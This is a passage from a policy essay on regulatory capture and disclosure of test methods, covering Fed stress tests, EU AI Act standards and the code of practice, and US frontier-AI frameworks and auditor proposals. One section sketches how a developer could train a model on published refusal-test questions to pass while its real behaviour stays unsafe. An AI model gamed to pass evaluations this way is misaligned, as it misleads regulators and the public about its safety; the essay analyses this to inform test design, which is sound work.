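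The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* finds that the rules regulators have proposed or adopted since 2025 would, on net, reduce the capital banks must hold. If requirements fall in 2027, it will take some work to tell how much of the fall came from publishing the models and how much came from other rule changes.

### The case for publishing the models

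Bowman argues mainly from due process that a company should be able to read the rules that bind it, and that officials should not set capital requirements out of public view. This has been hard to rebut since 2020, because a coefficient in a loss model can cost a bank billions of dollars. But a bank's right to see the equations and contest its result would not imply a right to see the next scenario while it can still rearrange its portfolio.

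Publication may also expose errors. Aiken and colleagues expect comments from academics and financial analysts as well as banks. Some early evidence suggests that comments lead to changes. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reported that two provisions of the final framework arose from them. But outsiders may not find the errors that matter most. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to make its test replicable, yet it still ran an outdated default model for years. Readers can spot faulty reasoning in the Fed's equations, but to check whether a coefficient still fits, they would need the detailed loan records that banks give the Fed.

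The argument for publishing the models that is most relevant to capture is that it exposes political meddling. Suppose a president's appointees want to help the banks and have staff change the credit card model so that it projects smaller losses. If the model is secret, outsiders see only that projected losses fell, which could have many causes, but if it is public, they can compare the old equations with the new ones and ask for an explanation. The staff memo summarized each proposed model change and its estimated effect on capital, so outsiders did not have to make the whole comparison themselves.

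That comparison shows what changed but not who wanted the change. Public comments help with this because the Fed generally posts them unedited on its website, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The Fed also published a review of the comments on the 2026 scenarios. Neither the comments nor the review would show what a bank's chief executive told a Fed governor in private.

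### Barr's case against it

Barr expects banks to fit their portfolios to the model. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 8% in a recession, but the published model predicts 8% for one and only 4% for the other. A bank that moves $50 billion from the first kind to the second cuts its projected loss by $2 billion without becoming any safer. If every large bank does the same, they all end up exposed to the same loans. Barr also fears that banks will neglect their own risk models and rely on the Fed's instead, creating a "model monoculture". Aiken and colleagues accept that this could happen.

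Barr's best evidence of gaming comes from the late 2010s, when some banks bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the test's. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they were short-term, and renewing them once a downturn had begun would have been ruinously expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem, but it arose while the models were still partly secret. Banks only had to guess that the Fed would test them against a deep recession, so secrecy protected the test less than Barr's argument requires. Publishing exact coefficients would probably reveal smaller and less obvious gaps, but he doesn't estimate how much this would reduce banks' capital. He points out that the Board didn't either, although it acknowledged that gaming would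 increase.

Governor Lisa Cook raised a narrower problem of timing. The Fed released the 2026 scenarios for comment before it measured the banks' balance sheets. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Cook, 2026), she warned that this gives banks "a window to change their answers", for example by temporarily reshuffling their securities. Under the October proposal, the Fed would measure banks on September 30 and release the scenarios around October 15. Banks could then no longer adjust to the scenarios before being measured, but they could still adjust to the equations all year.

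Barr's second worry is that banks will object to the parts of a model that raise their requirements and keep quiet about the parts that understate risk. This can bias a test even if every comment is true and no official gives in to pressure. Suppose the models contain ten errors, five that overstate losses by $1 billion each and five that understate them by the same amount, so the total is right. If the banks report only the first five, and the Fed checks and corrects them, projected losses will be $5 billion too low. To prevent this, the Fed would have to look for errors in the other direction whenever it accepts a correction, because few outsiders have billions of dollars at stake in finding them.

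He also expects the Fed to revise its models more slowly, and cites the outdated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test as a warning. The comparison is only partly fair. The Fed's staff defined a "model change" as a new model or a conceptual change to an existing one, so refitting the same equations to new data, which the earlier regulator never did, would apparently not require public comment. Delay is a greater danger when the existing equations ignore a new kind of risk, because the Fed would have to publish a proposal, wait for comments and reply to them before it could act. The Board also asked whether it should write the models into its regulations, which would make its stress tests much more like the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test.

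Barr would rather stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. Most banks would have a fixed buffer, probably 2.5%, and those with big trading businesses would have a higher one. The Fed could then change its models and scenarios freely, and he believes it would have no legal duty to publish them for comment, because the test results would no longer bind any bank automatically. He admits that requirements would fit each bank less closely. He would let the Board impose individual requirements in exceptional cases, but that would bring back some of the discretion that banks complained about before 2020.

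It is too early to call the new rules capture. The banks acted deliberately, and the Fed's statements suggest that the threat of a lawsuit led it to act. But Bowman and Quarles favoured disclosure anyway, a lawsuit is a public and lawful way to press a claim, and the shift away from the public interest is still only a prediction. The case for calling the rules capture will be much stronger if requirements fall in 2027 because the corrections all favour the banks.

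### What each kind of disclosure does

A regulator can publish some parts of a method and withhold others, though people on both sides of the dispute talk about "transparency" as if it were a single thing.

| What a regulator can publish | Who can use it | At the Federal Reserve | In an AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Courts, legislators and voters, to judge whether a change still serves it | In the 2010 law | The harm that the test should detect |
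| Equations | Researchers, to look for faulty reasoning | Published in October 2025 | How the tester turns answers into a verdict |
| Parameters | Critics, to compare an old version with a new one; banks, to find underpriced risks | Published in October 2025 | Number of attempts, tools allowed, pass mark |
| Coming scenario or questions | Mainly the company under test | Open to comment before the test | The tasks themselves |
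| Results | Investors, creditors and customers | Published for each bank | Scores for each model |
| Requests for changes | Journalists, rivals and courts, to look for undue influence | Written comments, but not private conversations | Letters and meetings about the method |

Deciding whether to publish is hardest for parameters, because the same numbers help both a critic looking for favouritism and a bank looking for a gap in the test. It is easiest for records of requests, which can embarrass a company but don't help it pass.

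### Publishing an AI test

For AI, the most sensitive item is the question set. Suppose a law requires a model to refuse at least 95% of 1,000 harmful requests, and 900 of them are public. A developer whose model refuses only 70% of such requests trains it on the public ones until it refuses all 900. The model also refuses 70 of the 100 secret requests, so it passes with a total of 97%, but in actual use it still answers three harmful requests in ten. A tester who reported the two groups separately would see 100% on the public requests and 70% on the secret ones, which is good evidence that the developer trained for the test.

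The Fed's calendar suggests another remedy. If the developer hands over a finished model on March 1 and the tester publishes the questions on March 15, that version cannot have been trained on them. The tester needs new questions each time, because the next version could be. Specialists may need far longer to write good tasks on hacking or pathogens than the Fed needs to write a new recession scenario, and publishing some of those tasks would also help attackers.

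The other choices are much safer to publish. If a tester publishes that it gives a model five attempts at each task, a critic can work out what the test is likely to miss. A developer might use this information to tune a model to stay just below the threshold, but the model can't memorise the answers from it.

The Trump administration has kept far more than the test questions secret. In early November 2026 it was refusing to release information on its voluntary framework for testing top AI models before they launch, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials may have good reasons to withhold the questions and the companies' trade secrets. But if the government cleared one company's model in a week and held a rival's for a month, outsiders could not tell whether the second model was more dangerous or its maker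 had fewer political allies.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from proving or refuting accusations of favouritism, which also hurts honest officials, but it is not itself evidence of favouritism. Officials could publish the framework's purpose, its thresholds and a log of requests from companies and political appointees while keeping every task secret. The dates on which each company submitted a model and received an answer would alone show whether some companies routinely wait longer than others, and developers could not train a model on them.

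## Standards bodies and codes of practice under the EU AI Act

Private organisations write much of the method for assessing AI risk in Europe and keep most of their working papers confidential. CEN and CENELEC turn the EU AI Act's broad duties for high-risk systems into harmonised standards. For general-purpose models, independent experts chosen by the European Commission wrote a code of practice with help from the companies that would have to follow it. Critics say large technology companies dominate the standards work and weakened the code.

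### From a broad duty to a procedure

Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks until what remains is "acceptable". A company that sells exam-marking software cannot tell from that word how many wrong marks are too many. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how such a duty becomes a procedure:

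1. **Request.** The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular topics. It did so in May 2023, before the Act was final, and sent an amended request in 2025.
2. **Drafting.** Experts on a joint committee called JTC 21 write the text by consensus. Seven Commission officials observe and advise, but they do not draft or vote.
3. **Enquiry and votes.** National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, collect public comments on the draft. They vote on it at this stage and normally again on the final text.
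4. **Review.** Commission officials check the finished standard against the Act and the request.
5. **Publication.** The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the duties it covers.

Governments and the European Parliament can still object after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

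The Commission controls the content of standards mostly through a veto. It says that it may not interfere with the technical substance of a standard that respects the law, but its checklist requires a text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. A dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. If a finished standard fails the review, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", but it told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans to do so.

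The third step has since weakened. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on an AI standard if the result of the enquiry is positive. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says the committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a serious gap that a consumer group had already found in the draft.

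### Who sits on the committee

Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, which usually charges a membership fee, and they typically pay for their own travel and hotels, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a critical investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office, while a small company will usually join only one. EU law also gives a place, but no vote, to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. The EU helps to fund them, giving the consumer organisation about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' organisation €366,000. This money has to cover all their work on standards, not just AI.

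CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added a few from conference pages and similar sources, for a total of 143.

| Employer or role | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
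| Others | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies. Microsoft and IBM had four each, as did the Chinese company Huawei.

The campaign group could not confirm every membership, and it saw no reason to expect that some kinds of member would advertise their role more than others. But consultants may well do so more than civil servants, because mentioning the committee on LinkedIn can win them clients. The list is also incomplete, since the Commission says there are more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, the list would be missing 57 of them, and the true share of corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%.

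The Commission has given two different answers about whether industry holds a majority. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about the figures, the European Commission (2025) called inclusiveness a priority but acknowledged that industry was still the majority. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission does not give the survey's response rate, and "independents" could include self-employed consultants who work for technology companies. The results are on an internal platform closed to the public, and even officials with access can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

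A head count may not matter much, because the national bodies hold the votes. The campaign group found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and that civil society had two of the 89 seats on the British one. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, although they have to present the position agreed at home. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work there and at most five write anything. Another expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. These are anonymous recollections, and the confidentiality rules make them hard to check. Some evidence points the other way. The association for small businesses runs the working group that drafts the risk-management standard, and civil society experts told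 the campaign group that they were improving the protection of rights.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, asking that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and require consultants to name their clients. The Commission answered that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude every AI provider and much of the expertise. This is a good reason to let companies take part, but it is a weak reason to withhold their names, because disclosing an expert's employer doesn't reduce the expert's knowledge. The Commission also argued that disclosing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

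The Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews their work. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press them for more openness. The legal position on access to the committee's papers is unsettled. In an April letter, the Ombudsman had pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to finished standards but took no position on minutes or lists of participants.

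### The risk-management standard in late 2026

The Commission's deadline for the standards was August 2025, according to University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had published the reference to the first one, EN 18286, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. This standard covers quality management, which is how a company organises and documents its work.

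The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft. The committee finished a version with a revised scope in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026)). CEN and CENELEC submitted it to their members in May 2026. Germans could comment from 11 September to 11 November, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) prices a copy at €173.40 or more. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, lists 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in preparation, including the first part of a framework for trustworthy AI.

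According to DIN's summary, the draft on risk management requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify acceptable levels. Suppose two companies sell exam-marking software, and each product marks 100,000 pupils a year. One company decides in advance to accept wrongly failing 1% of them, and the other decides on 5%. Both criteria are objective in that anyone could check whether the product meets them. Both companies may therefore have followed the draft's procedure correctly, although the second would accept wrongly failing 4,000 more pupils a year.

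Critics of the process object to a private committee deciding how much harm to people's rights is tolerable. The committee seems to have declined to decide this. After a standardisation request, years of drafting and a public enquiry, the company selling the product decides what counts as "acceptable" under the Act. If the Commission applies its own checklist strictly, it will have to ask whether criteria chosen by the provider leave room for arbitrary choices.

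### Did anyone gain from the delay?

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was "aware and concerned" about the late standards and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. The missing standards then became a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Companies that sell or use high-risk systems gained time and put off some costs. Banks were pleased (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains of overregulation and calls the amendments more cosmetic than real, because Brussels only bought itself time.

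The delay also leaves a job applicant whom a biased system rejects in 2027 with less protection than they would have had under the original timetable. Small companies are less certain of what the Act requires, since few can afford lawyers to work it out without a standard. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), who interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, describe harmonised standards as central to efficient compliance.

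The evidence that companies delayed standards deliberately concerns one dispute, over whether Europe should adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, as its quality-management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001, and American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it, according to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committee. Corporate Europe Observatory says that the dispute delayed the start of work on the European standard by more than a year, and that some of the people it interviewed suspected companies of causing such delays deliberately.

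The international standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a recruitment tool unfairly rejects 200 qualified women a year, and the company expects to pay €50,000 in legal claims, while repairing the tool would cost €300,000. If the company had to consider only its own risk, it could leave the tool alone, but the Act requires it to assess the harm to the women. The Commission ruled that the international standard was unsuitable, and the committee wrote a European one.

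The push for ISO/IEC 42001 has two of the three elements of capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The Act supplies an account of the public interest, and the companies acted deliberately. The third element, a shift in the method, is missing because other experts resisted the push and the Commission rejected it. The companies also had an innocent reason to prefer a standard they could use in every country.

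Deliberate delay is much harder to show. The companies gained from the delay, but the evidence does not show that they caused it, and nobody has produced a message in which a company asks its experts to slow the work down. When the dispute took place, the Commission had not yet proposed to tie the high-risk duties to the standards, so stalling was an uncertain way to get a postponement. The delay also has plenty of ordinary explanations. The committee spent its first year working on a request for standards to support a law whose text was still changing, and the Commission amended that request only in 2025. The committee also had to reach consensus among experts from many countries and address fundamental rights, which harmonised standards had not covered before.

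### Who wrote the code of practice

The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025.

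Almost 1,000 organisations and people asked to take part in drafting the code, but they did not all get the same access. The Act lets the AI Office invite model providers and national authorities to help draw it up, while civil society, academics and others may "support" the process. Providers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* accuses large technology companies of using this access to weaken the rules.

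Separate meetings could be defended because only the developers know in detail how they train and test their models, and because the code is voluntary, so the chairs needed a text that developers would sign. But neither reason required the meetings to be private. An outside specialist could have checked any claim by a developer that a test was impossible to run, if somebody had published the claim.

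### What changed between the drafts

| Point | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Named systemic risks | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
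| Other risks | Providers should consider further risks | Providers must follow a set process to look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights |
| Outside evaluation | Independent expert assessment where appropriate | Independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Risk modelling | Analysis of the pathways to systemic harm | A model of each identified risk, using methods that are at least state of the art, and an estimate of likelihood and severity |

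The list of risks best supports the charge that the code was diluted. By the third draft, large-scale discrimination had moved from the main list to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made protection of fundamental rights voluntary. The final code partly reversed the change by requiring providers to consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying systemic risks. Providers must assess the four named risks in every case, but they can still conclude that discrimination by their model is not a systemic risk.

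The narrower list has a legal justification. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and discrimination against job applicants is not specific to them, since a much simpler program can also discriminate. Bengio and Oliver also defended the first draft by saying that model providers would have to mitigate risks they were "uniquely placed to address". An employer or the maker of a recruitment tool can test for discrimination too, and the high-risk rules will require some of that testing. However, the same definition expressly mentions effects on fundamental rights. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules, and until they apply, neither they nor the rules for general-purpose models clearly require anyone to test the model behind a recruitment tool for bias.

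The requirement for outside evaluation became firmer. Companies used to be asked for outside assessment where appropriate, and could decide for themselves what was appropriate. Now a provider may do without outside evaluators only if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception is a weak point, because a company that offers low fees and little access may well find nobody.

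Companies complained that outside evaluation went beyond the Act, whose Article 55 requires evaluations without specifying who should carry them out. The Act's introduction weakens this objection because it mentions internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta's refusal suggests the companies did not get everything they wanted, though a company can also complain about a rule it has already softened.

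The code's written requirements for risk modelling also became more demanding. A provider must now describe how each systemic risk could lead to harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a number, a category or a description in words, and the choice of method depends on what counts as the state of the art. A company could therefore comply by giving either a carefully estimated probability or the word "low", as long as it can defend its method.

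Across the drafts, there was one clear retreat, and two requirements became stricter. Companies had better access than their critics and an interest in a shorter list of risks, but that does not prove that they caused the list to be shortened. The result also suited other interested parties. Researchers who work on catastrophic risk had long argued for concentrating on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and organisations that test models for those dangers gain work from a duty to hire outside evaluators. Anyone alleging capture by the companies would need records of what the companies asked for in the workshops, and would have to apply the same test to every other group that got what it wanted.

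The code also left part of the method to be settled later. Its eighth commitment requires each provider to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks. More than a year after the final text, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted that commitment and added a detailed checklist. Providers who want to avoid a dispute with the AI Office will probably treat the checklist as part of the method, although it went through no process comparable to the code's three rounds of drafts.

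### Should private bodies write the method?

The Commission's main argument for delegation is that writing standards requires highly technical people, many of whom work in industry. It also says that companies are the main users of the standards. A legislature would probably write test procedures badly. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation, who takes part in the standards work and is critical of it, accepts that the law would be even more complex if it included every technical detail.

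The AI standards took more than three years from the Commission's request to the first published reference, although speed is supposed to be another advantage of standards, since a committee can revise them without a new vote in Parliament. The chairs of the code needed less than ten months, and they did not have to obtain agreement from national delegations. A small group with a deadline can therefore be much faster than a large committee that works by consensus, but it also depends more on the judgement of the people chosen to lead it and on whoever gets to meet them.

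Compatibility with international standards is a better argument. A company that sells in thirty countries would rather run one set of tests than thirty, and customers share some of the savings. A third of CEN's standards and four-fifths of CENELEC's are adopted directly from international ones. This is mostly harmless for plugs and batteries, because people in different countries want much the same things from them. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows the danger for AI, because that standard was written with a different idea of whose risk matters.

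The case against delegation is that many of these technical choices are also value judgments. An engineer cannot determine through more careful measurement how often a system may wrongly refuse a loan, or whether it may make more mistakes about one group than another. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that provider discretion and industry involvement in standard-setting could dilute the limits on AI agents. Giorgi would let private bodies settle technical details but not questions of fundamental rights. The two are hard to separate because a single requirement can involve both. Requiring a "representative" dataset, for example, involves a statistical method and a decision about which groups have to be represented.

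Public authorities could set the acceptable levels of risk, and standards bodies could work out how to measure them. For exam-marking software, the Commission could say that no more than 1% of pupils may wrongly fail and that the rate may not differ between groups by more than a fifth. The standards committee would then specify the sample size, the statistical test and the records companies must keep. Companies could still lobby the Commission over the 1%, but governments and the European Parliament would be able to see the number and object to it. Setting such a level for every use of AI would not be easy, and some harms have no good unit of measurement yet.

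For general-purpose models, the researcher Patricia Paskov and three colleagues proposed in 2024 that the EU set up a public taskforce within the bodies created by the Act. The taskforce would develop and update standards for the tests that Article 55 requires. Paskov and her colleagues suggested that each test should measure what it claims to measure, give results that hold outside the laboratory and that other testers can reproduce, and work on different developers' models.

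A public taskforce could publish its members' employers and its reasons for choosing a test, which CEN and CENELEC have been reluctant to do. It could also act without waiting for consensus among the companies that would have to pass the test. But it would need people who know how to evaluate advanced models, and most of them work for developers, organisations that sell evaluations or groups that campaign on AI risk. The Commission needed a dozen officials just to comment on the high-risk drafts. If the taskforce had too few experts, it would have to borrow them from the companies it was meant to be independent of, and those companies would regain influence over the choice of tests.

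## Company frameworks and outside evaluators in the United States

California, New York and Illinois require each large developer to follow a frontier AI framework that it writes itself. No American state has asked a committee to write a common method for assessing advanced AI. In 2026, legislators, companies and campaigners proposed having outside evaluators check the developers' work, but most of these proposals would let the developer choose the evaluator.

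### What a self-written framework commits a developer to

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only in-house. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow its framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

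California can punish a developer that skips a promised test or lies about the result, but it can't punish one for promising an easy test. Suppose one company promises in its framework that five outside teams will each spend a month trying to get past a model's safeguards, while a rival promises only that staff will "test safeguards before release". The first company breaks the law if it hires only four teams, while the rival complies even if two employees spend just an afternoon testing.

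Schwab makes the same objection to New York's law in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, and adds that an outside auditor who checks only whether a company kept its promises solves little. Schwab argues that an assessor should also repeat the developer's capability tests, attack its safeguards and judge whether its framework is adequate. Schwab thinks this last judgement matters most and is the hardest to make, because no authoritative standard for adequacy exists.

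Even a weak framework is public, so a journalist can compare it with another company's and ask why it promises so much less. Such comparisons were harder when companies could keep their procedures private. It is hard to say how much pressure this scrutiny creates, since probably few customers will read either framework.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

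| Requirement | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, earlier version | SB 53 as enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer writes and follows it | Same | Same |
| Bar on release | If the model poses an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" | None | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Every year, of compliance with the developer's own plan | None; the developer describes its use of outsiders |

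Under SB 1047, developers would also have written their own safety plans, but a court could have asked whether a plan left an unreasonable risk, and a state agency would have written binding rules for the audits.

In July 2024 Anthropic asked California legislators to drop a proposed state oversight division and to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes rather than for inadequate precautions. Legislators removed the division in August and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. OpenAI still opposed the bill and said that Congress should regulate frontier AI. Newsom gave another reason for vetoing the bill, that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement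 with a federal agency. SB 53 adopted only a small part of this proposal, by letting designated federal rules replace its incident reports.

The most relevant change to SB 53 is that legislators removed its audit requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, records that under the earlier version of SB 53 the auditor would have had access to all the materials it reasonably needed, and the attorney general would have received the results. Legislators also removed audit clauses from bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots. By July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

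The committee's possible explanation comes from a letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. They argued that auditors need professional standards, certification and legal accountability, and that an AI auditing profession with those features was "virtually non-existent". The argument has some merit, but the letter opposed a different bill, AB 1405, so it is only indirect evidence of what happened to SB 53.

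By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the history shows a clear shift and deliberate lobbying, but there is weaker evidence that the lobbying caused the shift. Newsom published his reasons for vetoing SB 1047 and then convened experts, whose 2025 report recommended much of the approach that SB 53 takes. This could explain the design of SB 53 without any lobbying. The removal of the audit clause is a stronger candidate for capture because it left the state less able to verify companies' claims. Proving capture would require showing who got the clause removed.

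### Gathering evidence before fixing a method

In their Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues warn against settling on a method too early, but they also think that waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. They defend SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because it makes companies disclose the evidence behind their own practices, so that later laws can draw on it. They want California to go further by strengthening outside evaluation and making sure the state learns enough about serious incidents.

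The mortgage stress test shows the risk of fixing a method in regulation, since OFHEO wrote in a model of mortgage defaults and then didn't update it. But evidence from frameworks that companies write themselves may be hard to use. If one company reports that its model completed 30% of its own set of hacking tasks, and another reports 55% on a different set, legislators learn little about which model is more dangerous or which test is better. To get comparable evidence, a state could ask every developer to run a few common tests without setting a pass mark. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* similarly proposes a shared basis for comparing different evaluators' results without replacing their methods.

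The report discloses its contributors' later jobs, which critics could use to support opposite accusations. They could call the report too kind to companies because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. They could also call it alarmist because two other writers joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports work on AI risk.

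Neither critic would have proved bias. A later job suggests bias if the person was already seeking it while writing, had real control over the text, and changed it in the new employer's favour. According to the disclosure, the people who moved to the two companies did so after finishing their work, and Ball was not one of the writers. The central idea is also older than the moves, because it comes from the 2025 report that Newsom commissioned. Cuéllar and Singer worked on that report, so they were partly defending their own proposal. That interest seems more relevant than anyone's later employer, and readers can allow for it by checking the argument.

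### Who accredits, chooses, pays and sets the test

The Center for Democracy and Technology, which surveyed state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals, says outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise. But it warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than people. Much depends on who accredits the evaluator, who chooses it, who pays it and who sets the test.

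Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. The auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the Act, explain the audit's methods, disclose conflicts of interest and sign the report. State officials can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

Under the June 2026 version of California's SB 813, a seven-member commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for best practice. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI, and that the commission might make rules without the usual public procedure. The version Newsom signed on September 9, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission. By 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how an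 auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization", and each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use.

The Chamber's objection was reasonable, and it doesn't show that the Chamber caused the change. But the Chamber had opposed AB 1405 partly because AI auditors lacked common standards, which makes its later opposition to a commission that would have written some awkward. It could answer that established standards bodies, which have thousands of experts, should do the work. The agency must at least consider existing standards, and must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. AB 1405, which Newsom also signed, creates a state registry of auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

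The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would have a federal centre license evaluators. Each large developer would have to retain a licensed evaluator to verify its compliance twice a year and to assess whether its framework was adequate. This goes further than Illinois, where the auditor mainly checks compliance.

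Anthropic published a proposal the same month. Under it, an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would see the unredacted risk report, question the company, and publish a review that says where it disagrees. Anthropic suggested paying evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund to keep them independent of any one developer. Its position is now much firmer than in 2024, when it thought it was too early to know what standards a test should apply. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law also includes outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint presents as a list of duties what is really a sequence, in which the audits depend on steps that OpenAI did not state.

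The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal that would take the most control away from developers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, using money from an opt-in industry fee.

The White House accord of September 2026 restricts companies the least. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators but originally set no dates. In December the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the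 auditors have no deadline for finishing.

| Arrangement | Who accredits | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sets the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act (audits from 2028) | Nobody | Developer | Developer, by implication | Auditor, following "generally accepted" standards |
| California SB 813 | State agency | Developer, if it wants an audit at all | Developer may pay, at market rates | Evaluator proposes its own methods |
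| White House accord | Nobody | Developer | Developer, by implication | Not specified |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Federal centre | Developer, from licensed evaluators | Developer, by implication | Evaluator, under federal standards of practice |
| Anthropic's proposal | Possibly a government licence | Developer | Government or pooled fund suggested | Evaluator, reviewing the developer's risk report |
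| Federation of American Scientists | Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Industry, through an opt-in fee | Auditor, under the clearinghouse's minimum standards |

### Where a developer could shop for a lenient method

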